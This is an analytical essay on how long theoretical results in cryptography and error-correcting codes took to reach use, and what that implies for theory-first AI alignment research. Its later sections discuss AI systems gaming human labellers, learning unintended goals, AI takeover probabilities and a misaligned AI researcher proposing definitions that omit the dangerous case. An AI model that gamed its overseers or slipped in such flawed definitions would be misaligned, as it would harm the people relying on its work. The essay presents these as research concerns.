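Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began a series of critical papers in 2004 with *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They preferred the term "reductionist security argument" to "provable security" because a reduction proves only that one problem is as hard as another. They also argued that many proofs were so long and technical that hardly anyone checked them, and that loose reductions gave little information about real key sizes.

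One example is OAEP, a method of padding messages before RSA encryption that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published in 1994. Industry adopted it partly because of its proof. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish what people thought it did. Others soon found a different proof that works for RSA, but its reduction is looser, so it guarantees less security for a given key size.

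Menezes found a more harmful error in HMQV, a key exchange that Hugo Krawczyk presented in 2005. Krawczyk had dropped a check that the other side's public key is valid because he relied on his proof. Menezes showed that the proof was wrong and that some versions were open to attack without the check. Similarly, OCB2's designer left out a masking step that takes little computation because the proof seemed to allow it.

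Oded Goldreich, a co-author of the 1986 result on zero-knowledge proofs for NP, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), defending rigorous analysis against what he saw as a return to intuition. An error in one proof is a reason to check proofs more carefully. Designs without proofs also contain errors, and these are harder to find because nobody has written down what the design is supposed to achieve.

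The defenders' strongest evidence comes from SSL. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack the unproved random padding that browsers used with RSA. If a server revealed whether a message had correct padding, an attacker could send it about a million altered messages and work out the secret from the replies. By the early 1990s theorists had already defined security against attackers who submit messages for decryption, and OAEP, a padding scheme designed to meet that definition, was published in 1994. The older padding stayed in use, and in 2017 researchers found that Facebook and PayPal were still vulnerable to a version of the attack.

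By 2001 theorists had also proved that encrypting before tagging is safe in general, while the reverse order, which SSL used, is not. TLS kept SSL's order, and researchers found practical attacks on it for more than a decade. TLS 1.3 removed both that order and the old padding.

So attacks that could be foreseen from the definitions and proofs later worked against systems whose designers had ignored that theory. Koblitz and Menezes are right that a single proof few people have checked is a poor reason to remove a safeguard, especially when removing it saves as little as it did in OCB2.

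Even a flawless proof depends on its hardness assumption. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem behind Kyber. The algorithm was flawed, but Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai wrote that the episode showed how little anyone knows about quantum attacks. They suspect that very few people outside intelligence agencies study them.

### What a deployed guarantee can fairly mean

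For ML-KEM in a browser, one could fairly claim that a particular version of the code, on a particular type of processor, computes the function in the standard for every input. One could also claim that an attacker who can send messages and see the replies, but cannot read the computer's memory, would have to solve a lattice problem to learn anything about the key. Nobody has published a fast way to solve that problem, and the claim would include an estimate, with a stated margin, of how many steps the best known attack takes.

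Each part of that claim can fail separately. Dual_EC could have undermined the key before the verified code ran, and the Zcash circuits correctly proved the wrong statement. The claim also has to include its numbers, because a census with an epsilon of 17 and a survey with an epsilon of 1 can both be called differentially private.

This kind of guarantee also stops applying when the software changes, so Amazon reruns its proofs whenever its engineers change the verified code. The messaging app Signal does the same for parts of the post-quantum protocol it introduced in October 2025.

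## How long are the lags, and how far do they depend on where the clock starts and stops?

Polar codes took 11 years to get from Arıkan's paper to commercial 5G, or 65 years if the count starts with the Reed-Muller codes of 1954. In most other cases, too, the choice of start and end dates changes the lag by a decade or more.

### Two start dates and two end dates

A lag can reasonably start at either the possibility result or the first affordable construction, meaning the first that some buyer would pay for on the machines of the time. It can end at either the first real use, meaning the first product or mission, excluding trials, that relied on the result, or default use. The table gives lags in years, and a plus sign marks a case that had not reached the end point by 2026.

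| Case | Possibility result | Affordable construction | First real use | Default use | Shortest and longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed-Solomon codes | 1960 | 1968, Berlekamp's decoder | 1977, Voyager | 1982, compact disc | 9 to 22 |
| LDPC codes | 1960, Gallager's thesis | 1996, MacKay and Neal's tests | 2005, satellite television | 2005 | 9 to 45 |
| Public-key cryptography | 1976 | About 1980 | About 1980, telephone trunks | About 2017, half of web pages | 0 to 41 |
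| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 2013, Pinocchio | 2016, Zcash | None | 3 to 41+ |
| Lattice key exchange | 1996, Ajtai's theorem | 2017, Kyber | 2024, Chrome | 2025, half of Cloudflare's human traffic | 7 to 29 |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2006 | 2008, OnTheMap | 2021, census tables | 2 to 15 |
| Polar codes | 2008 | 2012, list decoder | 2019, 5G | 2019 | 7 to 11 |
| General-purpose FHE | 2009 | None | None | None | 17+ |
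| Program obfuscation | 2013 | None | None | None | 13+ |

Most of these dates could move by a year or two without changing much, but a few involve larger judgements:

- **Public-key cryptography.** The main evidence that the method was affordable in 1980 is that AT&T used it then, so the lag from that date is zero. For someone running a website, the method arguably became cheap only in about 2010, and the wait until half of web pages used it was then about seven years instead of 37.
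- **Differential privacy.** The workers on the OnTheMap commuting map didn't choose their protection either, so default use could date from 2008. The June 2026 ban also means that the Census Bureau reached default use and then had to give it up, which a single end date can't show.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** Digital signatures derived from these proofs reached ordinary users long ago. The dates here are for proofs of more general statements.
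- **FHE.** Counting Microsoft's 2021 password check would give a lag of 12 years, but it does without Gentry's method of refreshing ciphertexts.

For the cases that have finished, the median lag depends on both choices:

| | To first real use (seven cases) | To default use (six cases) |
|---|---|---|
| From the possibility result | 17 years | About 26 years |
| From the affordable construction | 7 years | About 12 years |

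Moving the start date changes the median more than moving the end date does. LDPC codes are the clearest example, with a lag of 45 years from Gallager's 1960 thesis but nine years from MacKay and Neal's 1996 paper. The longer figure measures how long people went without the benefit of an existing idea, while the shorter one is the right one for estimating when a method that already works well on current computers will reach products.

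### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Two American studies in the 1960s disagreed about the value of basic research, partly because they looked back over different periods. The Department of Defense began Project Hindsight in 1965 to find out which research had improved its weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of engineers and scientists examined 20 systems, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. For each system, they looked for science and technology that its predecessor had not used, then traced each item back to the people who first had the idea and tested it. They documented 710 of these "events" and thought a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many.

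Basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years to appear in a weapon. Some basic research done purely to extend knowledge took 20 years or more. In 1967 two of the project's leaders, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, reported that only 0.3% of the events came from research done purely to extend knowledge, and scientists wrote indignant letters to the journal *Science*.

The design of the study made a low number likely. The teams counted only events after 1945 and finished collecting data in 1967, so no lag longer than about 22 years could appear. They also left out anything the older weapon had used, which excluded the physics common to both generations. The final report acknowledges that an engineer's knowledge of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations comes from basic research, but treats that knowledge as education. It also warns that the project did not examine the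 role of basic science.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned a rival study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a chemistry technique. It followed some lines of research back to the 1850s. It traced ferrites from work on crystal chemistry in 1895, through telecommunications and magnetic theory, to commercial computer memories in the 1950s. About 70% of the events it recorded were research with no practical mission, and this kind of research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

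That peak falls at or beyond the edge of Hindsight's window, so the two sets of findings are less contradictory than they look. But Hindsight examined improved versions of existing weapons, while the other study examined largely new products, which probably draw more on basic science. Hindsight's counts also fell towards the early years of its window, which suggests that for mature weapons a longer window might not have found much more. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Defense Department's results. Five hand-picked successes are a weak sample, but Hindsight's cut-off was no more neutral, and each agency got results that helped to justify its own budget.

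Both studies worked backwards from successes, so neither could measure how often research leads nowhere. The same problem affects the table's start dates. Gallager's thesis counts as a start date only because LDPC codes later turned out to be good. In 1962 they were one of several promising schemes, and a forecaster couldn't have known which to time.

Choosing an earlier start date can make almost any lag longer. RSA decryption works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763, and counting from then gives a lag of more than two centuries to the first products. That figure is no use for forecasting, because Euler wasn't trying to encrypt messages and nobody was waiting for him to succeed. A start date is more useful for forecasting if people at the time could have recognised it as a start. Diffie and Hellman's paper meets that test because it described the problem and proposed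 a solution. The Reed-Muller codes don't meet it as a starting point for polar codes, because nobody in 1954 knew that a different choice of rows would reach capacity.

### What patents show

A study of patents avoids hand-picking cases by counting millions of them. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University linked 4.8 million American patents, filed from 1976 to 2015, to 32 million research papers published from 1945 to 2013. They measured distance by the shortest chain of citations between a patent and a paper, as Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) explains. A paper cited directly in a patent is one link away, a paper cited in that paper is two links away, and so on.

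Of the papers cited at least once, 80% connected to a later patent. Mathematics was the field farthest from patents, at an average of 4.97 citation links. Across all fields, the average delay between a paper and the patent application was 6.66 years at one link and about 20 years at six. If the delay grows steadily with each link, it would be about 17 years for a typical connected mathematics paper. This is only an interpolation from the all-field average, and mathematics could easily be slower. Jones says that discoveries bring benefits "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years".

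The 17-year estimate happens to match the median time from possibility result to first use, but the two numbers measure different things. MIT applied for its RSA patent in December 1977, eight months after the memo, so the lag to a patent application was under a year. RSA products took about three years, and widespread web encryption took 40. Many patents never lead to a product.

A citation is also weak evidence that an inventor needed the earlier work. Inventors and patent examiners cite papers for legal reasons as well as intellectual ones, and a chain of six citations can connect papers with little in common. The shortest chain may not be the route the idea took.

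The dates of the data limit the delays much as Hindsight's window did. No delay could exceed 70 years, and a paper published in 2010 had only five years to reach a patent. The averages also leave out papers that never connected to a patent. So the study is good evidence that a large share of science feeds into inventions within a generation, but its average delays are probably too short for research as a whole.

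### Program obfuscation and other unfinished cases

The seven cases behind the 17-year median all reached a user, which is largely why people cite them as precedents. Leaving out the failures introduces survivorship bias, and leaving out cases that are still waiting causes a related problem. The waiting cases are right-censored, meaning that we know the lag is at least some number of years but not how long it will finally be.

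A historian estimating the typical lag in 1990 would have found two completed cases, public-key cryptography at four years and Reed-Solomon codes at 17, and would probably have settled on about ten years. She might have left out LDPC codes, which had gone unused for 30 years and looked like a dead end. Zero-knowledge proofs were only five years old and would not be deployed for another 26 years.

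General-purpose FHE and program obfuscation are in that position now. General-purpose FHE remains too slow for most programs. Program obfuscation scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can learn its secrets by reading the code. A company could use it to give customers software containing a decryption key without letting them extract the key. Diffie and Hellman suggested something similar in 1976 as a way to turn an ordinary cipher into a public-key one.

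In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that the most natural version of program obfuscation is impossible. This version requires that a scrambled program reveal no more than someone could learn by running it on chosen inputs. Their proof uses an artificial program that outputs a secret when given a working copy of its own code. Anyone who has the scrambled program has such a copy and can use it to extract the secret, which they couldn't do if they could only see the program's outputs.

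They also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody should be able to tell which one a scrambled version came from. Researchers later derived a large part of cryptography from this goal, even though it sounds too weak to be useful. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and colleagues proposed the first plausible method in 2013, and others soon broke some of the tools it relied on. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based a method on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for longer. Obfuscation now has a definition and a construction, but nobody has made it efficient enough for useful programs.

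Doctors face the same statistical problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they usually solve it with the Kaplan-Meier method. It estimates what share of cases are still waiting after each number of years, using only the cases with at least that much history. For the nine cases in the table, counting from possibility result to first use, it works like this:

1. Differential privacy, public-key cryptography and polar codes reached use after 2, 4 and 11 years. Six of the nine cases, or 67%, were still waiting after that.
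2. Obfuscation has only 13 years of history, so it drops out of the calculation at that point.
3. Five cases have at least 17 years of history. One of them, Reed-Solomon codes, reached use in year 17. The share still waiting falls to 67% × 4/5, or 53%.
4. FHE also has 17 years of history and drops out next, leaving three cases. Lattice key exchange reached use in year 28, so the share falls to 53% × 2/3, or about 36%.

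The share first drops below half at 28 years, so the median rises from 17 years to 28. The median time to default use rises less, from about 26 years to 29. The 28-year figure would not change if obfuscation were dated from its 2001 definition, or FHE from the question Rivest and colleagues asked in 1978.

This median is still probably too low, because the list includes two famous unfinished cases but leaves out many obscure failures. If it also included seven ideas from before 1980 that nobody has used, the share still waiting would never drop below half, and the method would give no median. The method also assumes that unfinished cases have about the same prospects as finished ones. That is reasonable for FHE but wrong for a scheme like Merkle and Hellman's knapsack, which Shamir broke. A broken scheme has no lag to measure, so a fair count would treat it as never reaching use.

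The number of such schemes depends on whether each design or each idea counts as a case. NIST accepted 69 post-quantum designs as complete in 2017 and had chosen five of them for standardisation by March 2025. But many of the designs were competing for the same few places, and lattice cryptography reached users because one of its designs won. The table counts ideas, so success looks much more common in it than it was for individual designs.

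### Which step took longest

The lags also differ in where the time went. In years, the three stages were:

| Case | Possibility result to affordable construction | Affordable construction to first use | First use to default use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed-Solomon codes | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| LDPC codes | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| Public-key cryptography | 4 | 0 | 37 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 28 | 3 | 10+ |
| Lattice key exchange | 21 | 7 | 1 |
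| Differential privacy | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Polar codes | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| General-purpose FHE | 17+ | – | – |
| Program obfuscation | 13+ | – | – |

For LDPC codes, zero-knowledge proofs and lattice key exchange, the longest stage was making the method efficient enough to use, and neither of the unfinished cases has got past that stage. Part of the 36-year lag for LDPC codes was neglect, since computers were probably fast enough well before anyone checked. Reed-Solomon codes arguably belong in this group too, because Berlekamp's 1968 decoder still needed hardware that engineers built over the following decade.

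Public-key cryptography and differential privacy were slowest at the last stage. Both were practical for some users within a few years, but wider use depended on decisions by people with little reason to hurry, such as website owners, or with existing users to satisfy, such as officials at the Census Bureau. Polar codes had no single long delay. Of their eleven years, finding a good decoder took four, getting the codes into a standard took four, and bringing 5G to market took three.

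The middle stage, from a computationally practical method to a product, took at most nine years in every case that reached it. FHE and obfuscation have no entry in that column because they have not become practical. Starting the clock when a method becomes practical leaves out every idea that fails before then, so the seven-year median in the earlier table has the strongest survivorship bias of the four.

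The stages do not always happen in order. Hindsight's teams found that 41% of the research events they traced for the Lance missile happened after development had begun, as did 60% of those for Minuteman II. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering adds that in at least three projects, including Lance, developers had been wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. The engineers filled the gaps during development. Census Bureau staff also discovered gaps in the theory while preparing the 2020 count, and in cryptography the modern definition of secure encryption came after the first products.

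### Have lags shortened since the 1970s?

Lags are shorter for the more recent finished cases, but this comparison leaves out slow results from the same period that are still unfinished, such as FHE and obfuscation. The two results since 2000 that reached users did so in 2 and 11 years, while the two from the 1980s and 1990s took 31 and 28. A result from 2006 can't have a finished lag of more than 20 years, because only 20 years have passed.

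A fairer test gives every case the same amount of time. Obfuscation, the youngest, is 13 years old, so the test is whether each result reached a first use within 13 years. Of the five possibility results before 2000, only public-key cryptography did, compared with two of the four since 2000 (differential privacy and polar codes, but not FHE or obfuscation). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

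The time from a practical construction to its first use shows no clear trend either. In date order, from 1968 to 2017, the gaps were 9, 0, 9, 2, 7, 3 and 7 years.

One stage, from first use to widespread use, did become much shorter for secure web connections. Public-key cryptography took about 37 years to go from its first use to half of web pages, while lattice key exchange took about one year to go from deployment in Chrome to half of the human traffic at Cloudflare. Most of that improvement came from the earlier adoption of HTTPS, which nearly all websites that people visited used by 2024. A new kind of protection that websites had to adopt from scratch would not have that advantage.

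If anything, patent data point the other way. Ke, Teng and Min (2024), in *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions*, examined nearly 3.7 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2009 and found a recent trend towards citing older science. They measure a paper's age up to the year the patent was granted, so slower examination would make the science look older even if inventors used it just as quickly. Searchable databases may also have made old papers easier to find.

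Among patents that cited papers, those that cited newer work were more likely to rank in the most-cited 5% for their field and year. The advantage shrank when all the cited papers were of a similar age. The most influential inventions therefore tended to combine recent findings with some older ones, so it is hard to say when to start the clock for any of them.

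## What do these lags imply for theory-first alignment research?

The median possibility result took 17 years to reach its first use, or 28 years if unfinished cases are included. Several forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research much sooner than that. Theory-first researchers know they are short of time, but they start with theory because they expect alignment methods without it to fail.

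### Wentworth's case for definitions

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022) starts with a simple plan in which people label an AI's actions as good or bad and training rewards the ones labelled good. The AI may learn to do what looks good to the labellers, whether or not it is good. It may also learn a goal that fits the labels during training but not in new situations. Both errors can stay small until the system pursues its goal very hard. Wentworth compares this to a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when it was paid by the number of nails, then heavy lumps when it was paid by weight.

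Wentworth offers a counterexample from information theory to the common view that every measure breaks under enough pressure. Suppose a secure device leaks a radio signal, and its designers make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside. An eavesdropper may still learn something. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero because the cases −1 and 1 cancel out. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the internal signal exactly, and one who picks up a 1 has ruled out 0.

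Mutual information measures how much one signal reveals about another. Here it is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58. If the designers reduce it to zero, the leak is statistically independent of the internal signal, and no analysis of the leak can recover anything about that signal. Wentworth calls a definition that still holds when people optimise for it a "True Name". He wants True Names for concepts such as goals, optimisation and abstraction, so that researchers could inspect a trained system for goals its makers never intended.

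The example shows that robust definitions exist, but not that human values or an AI's goals have one. A guarantee based on such a definition also covers only the channels that somebody thought to include. Kocher recovered RSA keys by measuring how long computers took to perform private-key operations, and the security definitions had left out timing.

Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without the theory. His example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length that is never reused. He says it was obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. Diplomats were using it in the 1920s, about a quarter of a century before Shannon published his proof in 1949. But Wentworth argues that people also got encryption wrong repeatedly, and that without the theory it is hard to tell which parts of a design matter. The pad's history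 supports him. In the 1940s Soviet agencies reused some of their key pages, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

Companies sold public-key products before anyone had defined secure encryption, and engineers could usually repair the weaknesses later. Wentworth's case for doing theory first therefore depends on his claim that a misaligned AI would look fine until it was too late to repair.

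### Where the two main programmes stand

Agent foundations has not completed the first of the six steps, because researchers are still looking for the definitions. *How theory can help AI safety*, an essay by the research group Dovetail, discusses how good the future would be if an AI pursued a slightly wrong version of human values. Many beliefs about AI risk depend on the answer, but the essay acknowledges that no theorem supports any of them.

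Dovetail hopes for qualitative results and doesn't expect its work to produce formulas that engineers can plug numbers into. One such result would be that some training method produces an AI that accepts correction with a probability above zero. Further work would then have to show how large that probability is, since it could be one in a billion. Shannon's existence proof was much stronger, because it showed that nearly all random codes were good.

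The essay also suggests that theory could show engineers what not to attempt, as chaos theory did for weather forecasts a month ahead. A result like that could have a much shorter lag than the precedents, since nobody has to build or standardise anything. Engineers would still have to act on it, and their record of doing so is mixed. Browser makers kept using unproved RSA padding for years after theorists had defined the kind of attack that broke it.

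The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has got further on the narrower problem of predicting a neural network's average behaviour from its weights (the numbers learned in training) without running it. Take a network with one neuron that outputs 3x + 4y when that is positive and 0 otherwise, where x and y are random numbers from the standard bell curve. Averaging the outputs of 100 runs gives an estimate with a typical error of about 0.3, and cutting the error to 0.03 would take 10,000 runs. But 3x + 4y follows a bell curve five times as wide as the standard one, so we can calculate the average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, without running the network.

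ARC conjectures that for any network design there is a method of this kind that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) reports an algorithm that beats sampling on wide, many-layered networks with random weights. Better methods matter for safety because sampling is poor at finding rare failures. A model that causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests. ARC hopes to estimate the catastrophe rate from the model's internal workings and train the model to reduce it.

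Estimation is much harder for trained networks than for random ones, because training adds structure that the estimate must account for. ARC plans to detect this structure as it appears. It also needs a way to describe the inputs a model receives in real use and a mathematical definition of a good outcome. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the estimates it wants. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

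Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that the group cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. The test cases, called AlgZoo, include one with only 432 parameters. So ARC has a construction for a special case, but its general possibility result is still a conjecture. However, ARC has required computational efficiency from the start. Christiano says it is prepared to drop any method that doesn't scale as well as training, a requirement that would have excluded Gentry's first encryption scheme.

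Christiano describes the programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding those explanations is feasible. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI is broadly superhuman. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

Those goals amount roughly to a construction efficient enough to use. Only three of the nine precedents got that far within four years of their possibility result. ARC doesn't have its possibility result yet, and most of the nine are famous successes. So 10% looks high if ARC has only a few years and works at the historical pace. Christiano is counting on help from AI, which ARC's researchers already use extensively.

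### Subtracting the lags from the forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research have changed a lot in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

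The November version was a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of such a system arriving before 2029.

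The group changed its forecast because of a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR had spent August to October examining data inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

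Outsiders can't check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

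Other forecasters are less sure about 2027. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more sceptical. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work, where tasks are messier than in tests. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so he and METR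 are partly describing different companies.

The table assumes that somebody proves an accepted possibility result at the end of 2026, and compares the date of first use with three dates for automated AI research or general AI. The first date comes from a forecast by Lifland and colleagues, and the second from a forecast by Mowshowitz. The third, 2050, is an arbitrary late date for readers who distrust both forecasts.

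| Precedent | Lag | First use | If the date is end of 2027 | If end of 2028 | If end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, the fastest | 2 years | 2028 | 1 year late | Just in time | 22 years early |
| Public-key cryptography | 4 years | 2030 | 3 years late | 2 years late | 20 years early |
| Median from an affordable construction | 7 years | 2033 | 6 years late | 5 years late | 17 years early |
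| Median of finished cases | 17 years | 2043 | 16 years late | 15 years late | 7 years early |
| Median including unfinished cases | 28 years | 2054 | 27 years late | 26 years late | 4 years late |

The starting assumption is generous, because neither programme has such a result. Finding one can also take a long time. Gentry showed how to do fully homomorphic encryption 31 years after the question was posed. The median row starts to fit the early dates only with an enormous speed-up. If every step took half as long, a result from 2026 would reach its first use in 2035. Reaching first use by the end of 2027 would require moving 17 times as fast as the median.

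A deliberate slowdown would be of limited help. Christiano thinks that even a four-year delay is less likely than not. Four more years from the end of 2027 would give theorists until the end of 2031, enough time to repeat the two fastest precedents but not polar codes, which took 11 years. Differential privacy was fast largely because its definition came with an easy way to meet it, and an alignment theory would probably need the same luck.

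### Replies to "too slow"

Defenders of theory can answer that nobody knows the deadline. The AI Futures Project's forecast moved by about a year in three months, and it could move back. If general AI takes until 2050, theory begun in 2026 that took as long as the median finished precedent would be ready with time to spare, but theory that nobody began then would not be ready. The research is also cheap, and people who are good at it may not be equally useful in machine-learning engineering.

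The date of the first general AI may not be the right deadline either. Monitoring, regulation and limited use might keep early systems in check for some years but fail with much more capable successors, which is when theory could matter most. This argument assumes that the early systems leave people in control. Christiano thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, though developers might still apply them badly. He presents ARC as a backup for the remaining cases. He expects its work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

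Another reply treats automated research as help for theorists instead of a deadline. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that an unfinished theory can still guide the research of future AI systems. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising. On this view, a half-finished definition is useful even if humans would have needed decades to complete it.

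Readers of the post raised several objections:

- An hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent on the safety of existing systems. One reader thought short timelines cut the value of long-term research by a factor of ten.
- A mistaken theory could lead the AI researchers in the wrong direction.
- AI companies control most of the computing power, and their leaders may not want to spend it on a theory they don't respect. Another reader replied that outsiders can use publicly available models, but companies might stop selling access to their best ones.
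- The AI doing the research may itself be misaligned, in which case its alignment theory is hard to trust.

The last objection is weaker for mathematics than for most research, because we can check a proof by machine without trusting whoever wrote it. It still applies fully to definitions, because an AI could propose one that looks reasonable but leaves out the dangerous case.

The strongest reason to begin before the AI researchers arrive is that some work can't be divided among researchers. Suppose a theory needs 400 researcher-years of calculation, which can be divided, and three new concepts, each of which takes someone five years and builds on the one before. Four hundred researchers could finish the calculations in a year but would still wait 15 years for the concepts. If alignment theory is like this, a year of conceptual work now would help more than a large workforce later.

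Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that, in research generally, only a limited number of researchers can work usefully at once, because some experiments have to wait for earlier ones and large groups duplicate each other's work. Economic models usually assume instead that extra researchers always speed up progress by some amount. Trammell also warns that copies of one AI model share the same biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

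Trammell doesn't conclude that automated research will be slow, because AI researchers can share their notes instantly, developers may learn to make them more varied, and each could become more capable. He says hardly anyone has measured the limit. The coding precedents don't settle the matter either. The 54 years between Reed-Muller codes and polar codes look like a wait for one idea, but a larger and more varied group might have found that idea sooner, since the rediscovery of near-capacity codes began with a circuit designer from outside the field. A fast AI could also shorten a chain of pure thought more than it could shorten a chain of experiments.

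### Which steps AI could shorten

By late 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. At 1,000 lines an hour, reading the original would take more than nine working years and the shorter version about two weeks.

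Nobody has to read either version of the proof to know that its conclusion follows, provided that Lean is sound and the formal statement is the right one. Mathematicians agreed long ago on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, but alignment researchers have no agreed statement to prove. The Zcash developers learned how much the choice of statement matters when valid proofs about a faulty circuit allowed counterfeit coins.

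Experts still have to spend time checking results that lack a machine-checked proof. HAWK's designers confirmed the AI-written attack on their scheme within a day, but Anthropic's researchers took far longer to check the attack on weakened AES than the AI had taken to find it. If AI produces results faster than people can check them, checking becomes the slow step, unless researchers state their problems formally enough for a computer to check the results.

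At the possibility step, AI can already help with proofs much more than with choosing what to prove. It may be more useful for attacking definitions. One contrived program was enough to rule out the most natural definition of program obfuscation. An AI could search for such counterexamples continuously, and people can often verify one quickly. This could save theorists years of work on an unworkable definition.

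AI could probably save the most time between the possibility result and a practical construction, a stage that took more than 20 years in three of the precedents. An AI that periodically recalculated how much computation abandoned ideas require might have noticed well before 1996 that computers had become fast enough for Gallager's codes. It could also search for faster algorithms, though it couldn't speed up a method that is slow for a basic mathematical reason.

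Even if an AI did all this instantly, there would still be the seven years that a typical precedent took to go from a construction efficient enough to use to its first use. Some of that time goes on implementation, where AI already helps, for example in finding the flaw in Zcash's Orchard circuit. More of it goes on reaching agreement and building confidence. AI could build confidence faster by attacking candidate schemes more intensively, since a scheme that survives a month of intense automated attack may deserve more trust than one that a few busy experts have looked at over several years.

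AI can do least to speed up the decision to use a method. Slow decisions delayed web encryption for years after its cost had fallen. An AI developer could move faster, as Google and Yahoo did when they encrypted the links between their own data centres, because it trains and runs its own models and can change how it does so without its rivals' agreement. But a developer racing its competitors would also have to accept any loss of speed or performance the method caused.

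AI speeds up theory but also brings the deadline closer, so theorists gain only if it helps them more than it helps the people building more powerful systems. METR's doubling concerns well-defined tasks. Much of AI development consists of such tasks, but alignment theory has few so far. Christiano expects that AI's conceptual work may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance even as its technical work improves. Winer says that ARC's conjecture has already produced many concrete problems that researchers can divide up and give to specialists. An AI mathematician could start on those problems now, whereas agent foundations researchers would mostly have to formulate theirs first.

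## Where do cryptography and coding theory fail as a guide to alignment?

A forecast based on past lags assumes that alignment theory would pass through the six steps at roughly the speed of codes and ciphers. In the lecture *Cryptography and AI* (2025), the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan called his own field "theory first" and machine learning "empirical". Theory-first alignment would apply the cryptographers' approach to machine-learning systems. Most of the differences between the fields should slow progress through the steps, but adoption could be much faster.

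### A goal without a definition

Error correction and secrecy have exact definitions, so people who otherwise disagree can agree on whether a scheme meets them. Alignment has no such definition. Vaikuntanathan told his audience that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment". Defining it as "what people want" is not exact, because what people want depends on which people are asked, how well they understand the consequences, and situations that nobody has thought to ask them about.

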